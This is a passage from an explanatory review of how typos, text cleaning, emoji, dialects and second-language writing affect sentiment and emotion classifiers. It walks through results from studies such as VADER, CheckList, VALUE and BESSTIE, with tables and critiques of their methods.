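| No correction | 65.8 | not rated |
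| Google Translate, into English and back | 21.6 | 37.9% |
| Spelling corrector | 61.2 | 35.8% |
| Language model's guesses for unknown words | 61.0 | 26.8% |
| BanglaT5, into English and back | 16.6 | 21.1% |
| Spelling corrector, then a paraphrasing model | 20.4 | 20.8% |
| Language model's guesses for random words | 44.2 | 10.4% |

Measured by BLEU, the comments as people typed them were closer to the hand-corrected versions than any program's output was. BLEU penalises good paraphrases, which is unfair to the translation methods, but the speakers also had a low opinion of those methods.

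Elahi's team chose Google Translate, which had the highest human rating, and fine-tuned seven models on the translated comments. All seven did worse than the same models fine-tuned on the originals. F1 fell by 0.01 for one model, 0.02 for four and 0.03 for two, and the best score fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

This result does not show that the errors were harmless. Translating a comment into English and back also rewrites the words that were correct, so the loss is the net effect of that rewriting and any benefit from cleaner spelling. The spelling corrector would have been a fairer test because it left most of the text unchanged and had nearly the same human rating, but the team did not run the sentiment models on its output.

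Spell-checking can also push different classifiers in opposite directions. Kavanagh, Greenhow and Jordanous (2023), in *Assessing the Effects of Lemmatisation and Spell Checking on Sentiment Analysis*, ran six spell-checking set-ups on 438,157 reviews of seven mental health apps. Half of the set-ups used a dictionary extended with 230,659 slang terms and app names. The researchers then scored the reviews with a version of RoBERTa and with VADER, a lexicon classifier made for social media. RoBERTa found the most sentiment in reviews without spell-checking, while VADER found slightly more after one of the spell-checkers had run. The average scores differed by at most about 0.05 for RoBERTa and 0.03 for VADER, on a scale from 0 to 1.

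These scores measure how much sentiment a classifier finds, not whether it is right. Kavanagh's team assumed that finding more is better and checked this on Amazon reviews, where the scores were highest for one-star and five-star ratings and lower in between. This shows that the scores generally follow real opinion, but not that the extra sentiment VADER found after spell-checking was correct. A spell-checker that turned an unknown name into "great" would also raise the score. The difference in direction is still plausible, because a word list benefits when a word becomes one it contains, while RoBERTa can often interpret the original spelling and loses it when the correction is wrong.

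### Hand-corrected tweets

Three of these teams had tweets or comments that people had corrected, but none ran its sentiment classifier on them. Van Hee's linguists corrected 100 tweets and Elahi's team 1,000 comments. Satapathy's team had one person rewrite all 4,000 tweets in plain English, but used the result only to check how closely the program's output matched it. The similarity was at least 0.8 for 85% of the tweets, based on sound codes rather than spellings. The team could have measured the effect of errors directly, because it had the original tweets, the corrected tweets and the labels.

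The comparison would not need many tweets. If hand correction turned 60 wrong answers into right ones and 30 right answers into wrong ones per 1,000 tweets, the net gain in accuracy would be 3 points. The standard error would be about 1 point with 1,000 tweets and half that with 4,000.

By Van Hee's figures, the program made 40% of the needed corrections and raised the score by about 1.4 points on the 2013 tweets and 1.6 on the 2014 tweets. If the gain grew in proportion to the corrections, perfect correction would add roughly 3.4 to 4.1 points, close to the two to four points that the experiments with inserted errors suggest. This estimate is fragile because the same program lowered the score in cross-validation, and the errors it missed may matter more or less than the ones it fixed.

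Experiments that rely on automatic correction can badly underestimate the effect of errors. In the translation test by Náplava's team, an automatic corrector improved results only about a tenth as much as human correction did. Translation is a different task from sentiment classification, but the result is a reason not to treat a small gain from a normaliser as proof that errors do little harm.

### Stretched words, capitals and exclamation marks

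Perfect correction would also remove some evidence of opinion. Brody and Diakopoulos (2011) argue in *Cooooooooooooooollllllllllllll!!!!!!!!!!!!!! Using Word Lengthening to Detect Sentiment in Microblogs* that people repeat letters to stress a word, just as they draw it out in speech. They sampled half a million tweets from one day in March 2011 and grouped words that differ only in how often a letter is repeated, such as "nice" and "niiiice". They treated the most common form in each group as standard and the rest as stretched.

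By that count, 17.4% of the tweets contained a stretched word. This is probably too high, because the method reduces every repeated letter to one before grouping, which puts "too" in the same group as "to" and "good" in the same group as "god". Counting only dictionary words with at least two extra letters lowers the figure to 4.4%.

Stretching often marks an opinion. In the stricter count, words from a standard sentiment lexicon made up 48% of the heavily stretched words but about 14% of all words in the sample. Lexicon words also had more spellings on average, 2.41 compared with 1.79 for other words. This is compatible with Van Hee's finding that opinion words rarely needed correction, because heavily stretched words were only about 0.4% of all words and most non-standard spellings in tweets are of other kinds.

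*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) measured how much punctuation and capitals affect the strength of feeling that readers see in a tweet. Hutto and Gilbert wrote six to ten versions of each of 30 tweets, so that "Yay. Another good phone interview." also appeared as "YAY! Another GOOD phone interview!" Thirty people rated the strength of the feeling on a scale that went up to 4.

| Change to the tweet | Average increase in rated strength |
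|---|---|
| First exclamation mark | 0.291 |
| Second exclamation mark | 0.215 |
| Third exclamation mark | 0.208 |
| Opinion words in capitals | 0.733 |

Raters scored "good" at 1.9 and "great" at 3.1, so writing "good" in capitals moves it more than half of the way to "great". The increases applied equally to positive and negative tweets.

Capitals and exclamation marks therefore strengthen an opinion without reversing it. Deleting them should rarely turn a positive tweet negative, but it can matter when a tweet is close to neutral or contains two opinions. In "food was good, service was TERRIBLE!!!" the capitals and exclamation marks help show which opinion is stronger, which determines the correct label under SemEval's rules.

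Hutto and Gilbert built these increases into VADER, along with rules for negation, words like "very", and the word "but". Adding the rules to other lexicons and trained classifiers raised F1 by 2.1% on average. Capitals and exclamation marks account for only part of that gain.

### Why removing the features made no difference

The winning system in the 2013 SemEval contest seems to contradict these findings. Mohammad, Kiritchenko and Zhu (2013), in *NRC-Canada*, gave their classifier separate counts of stretched words, emoticons, repeated punctuation, words in capitals and hashtags. They then retrained it, leaving out one group of features at a time.

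| Features left out | Change on tweets | Change on text messages |
|---|---|---|
| All sentiment lexicons | −8.60 | −8.73 |
| Lexicons learned from tweets | −5.24 | −1.34 |
| Lexicons compiled by people | −1.57 | −2.82 |
| Word and letter sequences | −7.25 | −1.19 |
| Letter sequences only | −1.92 | +0.48 |
| Stretched words, emoticons, punctuation, capitals and hashtags | +0.14 | −0.18 |

Dropping the counts made almost no difference. Mohammad and colleagues explain that the tweets still contained "soooo" and ":)", which the classifier could learn from as words or strings of characters, so the counts were redundant. A cleaning program that rewrites the tweet, by contrast, would remove the evidence from every feature at once.

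The rest of the table suggests learning non-standard forms instead of correcting them. The team built two lexicons automatically, one from tweets with hashtags such as #good and #terrible and the other from Sentiment140's tweets with emoticons. Lexicons learned this way include the spellings that people on Twitter use often. On tweets, the two automatic lexicons contributed more than three times as much to performance as the three compiled by people. The compiled lexicons contributed more on text messages, so part of the benefit was specific to Twitter. The automatic lexicons are also much larger, so spelling cannot explain all of their advantage.

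### Cleaning one tweet

Suppose someone tweets "sooo happyyy!!! :)". A typical cleaning program would process it as follows:

| Step | Text afterwards | What the step deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to lower case | sooo happyyy!!! :) | Nothing here, but "HAPPYYY" would lose its capitals |
| Shorten stretched words | so happy!!! :) | The emphasis on both words |
| Remove punctuation | so happy | The exclamation marks and the smiley, which consists of punctuation marks |
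| Remove very common words | happy | "so", which strengthens "happy" |
| Reduce words to a stem | happi | The dictionary spelling |

Shortening stretched words helps a lexicon classifier that lists "happy" but not "happyyy", though it may do little for a language model that has seen "happyyy" many times. The next step deletes exclamation marks, although three of them would add about 0.7 to the rated strength of the sentiment by Hutto and Gilbert's figures. The last step, stemming, would undo the benefit of shortening for a lexicon of full words, because it turns "happy" into "happi", which isn't in the lexicon.

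The label still fits because "happy" alone is clearly positive. But if the tweet had ended in ":(", it would probably be sarcastic, and the program would have reduced it to the same text, so no classifier could tell the two apart. A tweet like "on my way to work :(" would lose its only sign of feeling.

The order of the steps also matters. A program that replaces ":)" with "smiling" has to do so before it removes punctuation, or there will be no smiley left to replace.

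### Emoji, hashtags and mentions with BERT

Al Sharou and colleagues tested the effect of such deletions on a fine-tuned BERT. From a set of tweets to US airlines labelled positive, negative or neutral, they kept the roughly 10,400 whose labels had the highest confidence score. They removed one kind of noise at a time from the training and test tweets, retrained the model and averaged the results of three runs. On the untouched tweets, the model's F1 averaged over the three labels was 0.853.

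Removing punctuation, emoji, hashtags, mentions or foreign words lowered the score, while removing links or converting the text to lower case raised it. Removing punctuation caused one of the larger losses, partly because it also deletes emoticons such as ":-)". Hashtags in this set are often single opinion words like "#mad" and "#senseless".

No single change moved the score by more than about 4%, and the baseline varied by about 3% between runs (a standard deviation of 0.026). When Al Sharou's team removed everything at once, the model scored below the baseline. Removing only links and capitals scored above it, but that result is somewhat inflated because the team chose what to remove by looking at scores on the same test tweets.

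The loss from removing mentions has little to do with how people express feelings. In this dataset, 32.0% of the tweets with "@VirginAmerica" were positive, compared with 10.9% of those with "@united". A classifier can use the airline's name to guess the label, but it would guess wrongly if the airlines' reputations changed. So a drop in the score after deletion does not prove that the deleted item expressed sentiment.

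Replacing emoji and hashtags with ordinary words did not improve the sentiment score over leaving them in place. Similar replacements were among the changes that together raised the accuracy of Satapathy's lexicon classifier by 4 points. BERT can learn what an emoji or hashtag indicates during fine-tuning, as long as its tokenizer keeps them distinct, but with a word list, someone has to add an entry or a translation.

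### Normalisation and newer models

Researchers now clean tweets less than they used to. According to *Sentiment Analysis in SemEval* (2025), a review of the systems entered in the SemEval contests, teams that use transformers (the family of models that includes BERT) preprocess tweets less than other teams. Most systems convert text to lower case and remove links and mentions, but few correct spelling. The review describes the value of removing punctuation as controversial. These choices are only indirect evidence of what works, since a team may skip spelling correction to save effort.

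*Best Preprocessing Techniques for Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares uncleaned text with text processed by spelling correction, stemming, the removal of common words and several kinds of cleaning, including the conversion of emoji to words. It applies the steps in one fixed order, so it cannot detect effects of order like the one with the smiley. It does not test hand correction.

When Ryu's team inserted three kinds of error at once, GPT-5.4 changed only 2.1% of its answers about stereotypes. If the model is as stable on sentiment, perfectly correcting text that noisy could raise its accuracy by about two points at most.

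Real tweets have far fewer errors than that, so the possible gain from correcting them would probably be smaller, but the risk from automatic correction would not shrink in the same way. A normaliser as accurate as Van Hee's would still make about 13 wrong changes in every hundred tweets, and a current model might well have understood the original words.

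## Tests of systems in use and of different groups' writing

People who pay for a sentiment service cannot retrain it or see how it works, but they can send it a message with and without a small change and compare the results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a testing method called CheckList and used it on three paid services (Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend) and on BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2.

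CheckList has three kinds of test:

- An invariance test changes a text in a way that should not affect its label, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters. The prediction should stay the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet at an airline should not make the result more positive.
- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with obvious labels, such as "The food is not poor."

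Invariance and directional tests need no labels, so Ribeiro's team could run them on unlabelled tweets to airlines. In an invariance test, they counted a failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so the failure rate can be slightly lower than the flip rate. The table gives failure rates in per cent. The last two rows are minimum functionality tests and the others are invariance tests.

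| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a random link or handle | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Change a neutral word | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
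| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

Typos changed up to about one in ten predictions. For all five systems, they changed fewer predictions than replacing one neutral word with another, such as "the" with "our", or one place name with another. Many tweets are probably so close to the border between two labels that almost any edit can change the prediction. Some typos were also in places where they could hardly matter, as in "@JeBtlue" for "@JetBlue". Typos in opinion words would probably change more predictions, but the results do not show them separately.

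Links and handles changed the output of Amazon's service more than twice as often as typos did. This fits the finding by Al Sharou's team that removing links raised BERT's score. Failure rates were highest on correctly spelled sentences with a negation, but these sentences were invented, so the rates are not comparable with those on real tweets.

BERT and RoBERTa were trained only on film reviews, but they beat the commercial services on almost every test that did not depend on the neutral label. However, they mislabelled 95% and 82%, respectively, of plain neutral statements like "The company is Australian", because their training set, SST-2, had no neutral examples.

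### What the failure rates mean for a customer

The failures occurred in products that companies were selling for use on social media. Ribeiro's team spent about five hours with the Microsoft group responsible for one of these products. The group already had in-house tests for negation and emoji, but in the session it thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about.

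But someone testing a service from the outside sees only its output, so they cannot tell why it fails. The cause could be the training data, the tokenizer or the threshold between neutral and negative.

A failure rate does not measure how often a customer will meet the failure. The typo test added a typo to every tweet, so if only a third of a company's messages contained one, Amazon's 10.4% failure rate would become about 3.5% of all messages. Passing a test is weak evidence too. All three services correctly labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a service can pass this simple check and still be unfair.

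The figures are also old. Ribeiro's team ran the tests in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020, but vendors update their services. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) looked for such shifts in the sentiment services of Google, Amazon and Baidu, and *HAPI* (2022) compared commercial services in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Between two tests, an update to Amazon's service changed about 10% of its predictions on IMDb reviews, about the same share as a typo had changed on tweets, but its accuracy moved by only about 1 point. With two labels, every changed prediction goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so roughly 5.5% of the reviews changed in one direction and 4.5% in the other.

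Newer audits of cloud services have concentrated on hate speech. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) found that Google's moderation service flagged too much harmless text, while Microsoft's often missed hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared five services, including Google's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend, and describes research on such systems' failures as limited. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (2024) covers sentiment in Bengali, but it tests for bias linked to the identities expressed in a text, not for the effect of spelling. CheckList's typo figures are therefore still useful evidence of what can go wrong, but they are not a useful description of what these companies sell today.

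### African American English

A typo test also treats every unusual form as a mistake, but some follow grammatical rules and recur in a person's writing. In African American English, for example, the two negative words in "He don't have no camera" express one negation. A classifier that reverses the sentiment at each negative word would wrongly label "this film don't have no charm" as positive.

In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how much such differences affect models. They wrote rules for 11 features of African American English and used them to rewrite GLUE's test sentences, including the 1,821 in SST-2. The rules can turn "We are better than before" into "We better than before", and "She studies linguistics" into "She study linguistics". They also used a separate dictionary of 1,988 word pairs to replace vocabulary and spellings, for example changing "with" to "wit".

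Three Atlanta speakers of the dialect judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. For every rule they checked, a majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes. Ziems's team then built a smaller set, with 592 SST-2 sentences, in which speakers had either confirmed each rewrite or supplied their own. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent.

| Training text | Original SST-2 | Grammar rewritten | Grammar and vocabulary rewritten | Confirmed or written by speakers |
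|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| Rewritten English | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 92.8 |
| Both | 94.8 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.2 |

The model trained on standard English lost 2.2 points on the fully rewritten sentences, of which grammar accounts for 1.4. The total loss is about what models of that generation would lose to typos at the rate found in tweets. A spelling corrector would not recover most of it, because most of it comes from grammar. Training on both kinds of text recovered 1.5 points without lowering the score on the original sentences. Because the dialect is regular, a model can learn it much as it learns standard grammar.

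The 2.2 points may misstate the loss on real writing. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that their rules put dialect features almost everywhere they fit, whereas real speakers choose when to use them. The rules also inserted constructions with the word "ass" into 31% of the SST-2 sentences. These constructions can serve as a pronoun or an intensifier in the dialect, but speakers in the study found them sensitive, so the team left them out of the validation. Some of the loss may come from RoBERTa treating the word as an insult. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) extends the method to 50 English dialects and 189 rules, but tests it on question answering, translation and parsing, not sentiment.

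The effect is larger on real tweets, though for emotion rather than sentiment. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) used tweets that people in Los Angeles posted between 2010 and 2014. A program scored each tweet for features of African American English, and annotators labelled the emotions in 875 of the tweets. Only African American speakers of the dialect labelled the tweets with many of these features.

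SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier based on BERT, wrongly labeled as angry 25% of the non-angry tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often on tweets with many dialect features as on those with few. It also missed joy four times as often in the tweets with many.

Several choices in the study affect the size of these gaps. The team counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of 0.05 or more, a very low threshold that produces many false positives. The study's measure of dialect includes swear words and the n-word, so tweets with high dialect scores contain more of them by design. These words seem to cause part of the gaps, since the models' labels followed the profanity-based features more closely than the dialect speakers' labels did. Only three people labelled the dialect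 tweets, with one or two per tweet.

### Australian, Indian and British English

Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *BESSTIE*, collected Google reviews of places in Australia, India and Britain, and Reddit comments from forums about each country. They used Reddit because access to X cost too much. To make the reviews harder to classify, they kept only those with two or four stars. For each country, one native speaker of its variety of English labelled the texts positive or negative and marked sarcasm. They then fine-tuned nine models on each country's texts. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two labels and the nine models.

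| Task | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The 30-point gap between Australian and Indian reviews is probably due more to a few of the models than to Indian English. One of the nine, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters), averaged 0.45 on the Google reviews, where calling every review positive would score about 0.43. Mistral's model, the best of the nine, averaged 0.91 over the three countries. Since no score can exceed 1, it must have scored at least 0.71 on the Indian reviews.

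In an earlier trial, the same team trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on the two-star and four-star reviews, using the star ratings as labels. It scored 0.79 on the Australian reviews, 0.76 on the Indian ones and 0.81 on the British ones, a gap of at most 0.05.

The 9-point gap on Reddit is a better guide, but the comments differed in more than dialect. The Indian comments were the shortest, averaging 27 words compared with 52 for the Australian and 38 for the British, and some mixed English with other languages.

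Srirag's team also searched Mistral's mistakes for dialect features, meaning grammar or vocabulary that differs from standard English. They found 97 in 90 misclassified Indian texts, against 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. They take this as a sign that regional variation makes Indian texts hard to classify. But they did not count the features in the texts that Mistral classified correctly. If Indian texts in general contain about one feature each, the count is not evidence that dialect caused the mistakes.

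The team also fine-tuned Mistral on one country's texts and tested it on another's. Its sentiment scores stayed fairly stable, which weakens the dialect explanation for sentiment. Its sarcasm scores fell noticeably, which makes sense because readers often need local knowledge to recognize sarcasm.

### Second-language writers

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, found that language models did better on texts by non-native speakers of English than on texts by native speakers, even though people make more grammatical errors in a second language. They asked 124 people from both groups to write texts that fitted a given answer, then had five language models work out the answer. One of the ten tasks used Amazon food reviews, where the answer was a rating.

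| Model | Accuracy on native speakers' reviews | Accuracy on non-native speakers' reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.75 | 0.79 |

All five models did 2 to 7 points better on the non-native speakers' reviews. The models tended to rate native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended. When GPT-4o got a rating wrong, the rating was too positive in about 60% of cases for native speakers and 50% for non-native speakers. The figure was 70% for native speakers who had learned English from people in countries such as Britain, the United States or Australia. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to cultural differences. Understatement would produce the same pattern if native speakers wrote "not the best" where others wrote "bad".

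Most participants rated their English at C1 or C2, the top two levels of the European scale, so the result does not apply to beginners. The task also started from only about 100 reviews. Still, the result is a reason for caution in reading experiments like that of Yin's team, which inserted students' errors into film critics' sentences. Such experiments measure only the effect of the errors, but people who make those errors may also choose plainer words, which help a classifier.

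### Conclusions drawn from tweet sentiment

When a classifier makes different errors on different groups' writing, a researcher can mistake those errors for a real difference between the groups. Dorn's team matched tweets to neighbourhoods and found more predicted anger where more of the residents were African American (a correlation of 0.27), and slightly less predicted joy (−0.10).

A made-up example shows how false alarms could create such a pattern. Suppose that 20% of the tweets in each of two neighbourhoods are angry, and that a classifier detects 90% of the angry ones in both. In one neighbourhood everyone writes standard English, and in the other everyone writes in the dialect. With SpanEmo's rates of false alarms, the measured shares of angry tweets would be

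0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 38%

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 66%

The second neighbourhood would look far angrier, although the two are equally angry. The gap would be smaller between real neighbourhoods, which mix both kinds of writing. The correlation may also partly reflect real differences in mood. Dorn's team had human labels for only 875 tweets, too few to check each neighbourhood.

The wording of a prompt can change the finding even when the tweets and the model stay the same. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* uses automatic sentiment classification to support the claim that tweets mostly share scientific papers in a neutral tone, while news articles about them are mostly positive. Its team had GPT-4o-mini score 18.6 million tweets twice, once with definitions of positive, negative and neutral in the prompt and once without,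 and then ran a RoBERTa classifier pretrained on tweets.

| Classifier | Neutral | Positive | Negative | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, labels defined | 72.3% | 16.7% | 13.2% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, labels not defined | 47.9% | 36.9% | 14.2% | 22.7 points |
| RoBERTa pretrained on tweets | 78.3% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 5.3 points |

(A tweet counts towards a label if its score for that label is at least 0.5, so the rows do not add up to exactly 100%.)

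Removing the definitions from the prompt cut the neutral share by 24 points, so at least 4.5 million tweets changed label. By comparison, GPT-5.4 changed only 2.1% of its answers when Ryu's team inserted errors. Without the definitions, neutral was still the largest group but made up just under half of the tweets, although the paper describes its conclusion that the majority are neutral as robust to the change of prompt. The change would be a bigger problem for a researcher interested in the balance of opinion, because positive tweets outnumber negative ones by 3.5 points with one prompt and by 22.7 with the other.

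The definitions probably bring the result closer to the truth. In the paper's examples of disagreement, the model without definitions labelled plain announcements of findings as strongly positive or negative. Two earlier studies cited in the paper found that 82% and 95% of tweets about research were neutral. A direct check would take little work. Human labels for 500 randomly chosen tweets would give the neutral share to within about 4 points either way, easily enough to tell 72% from 48%. The people labelling them would also need a definition of neutral.
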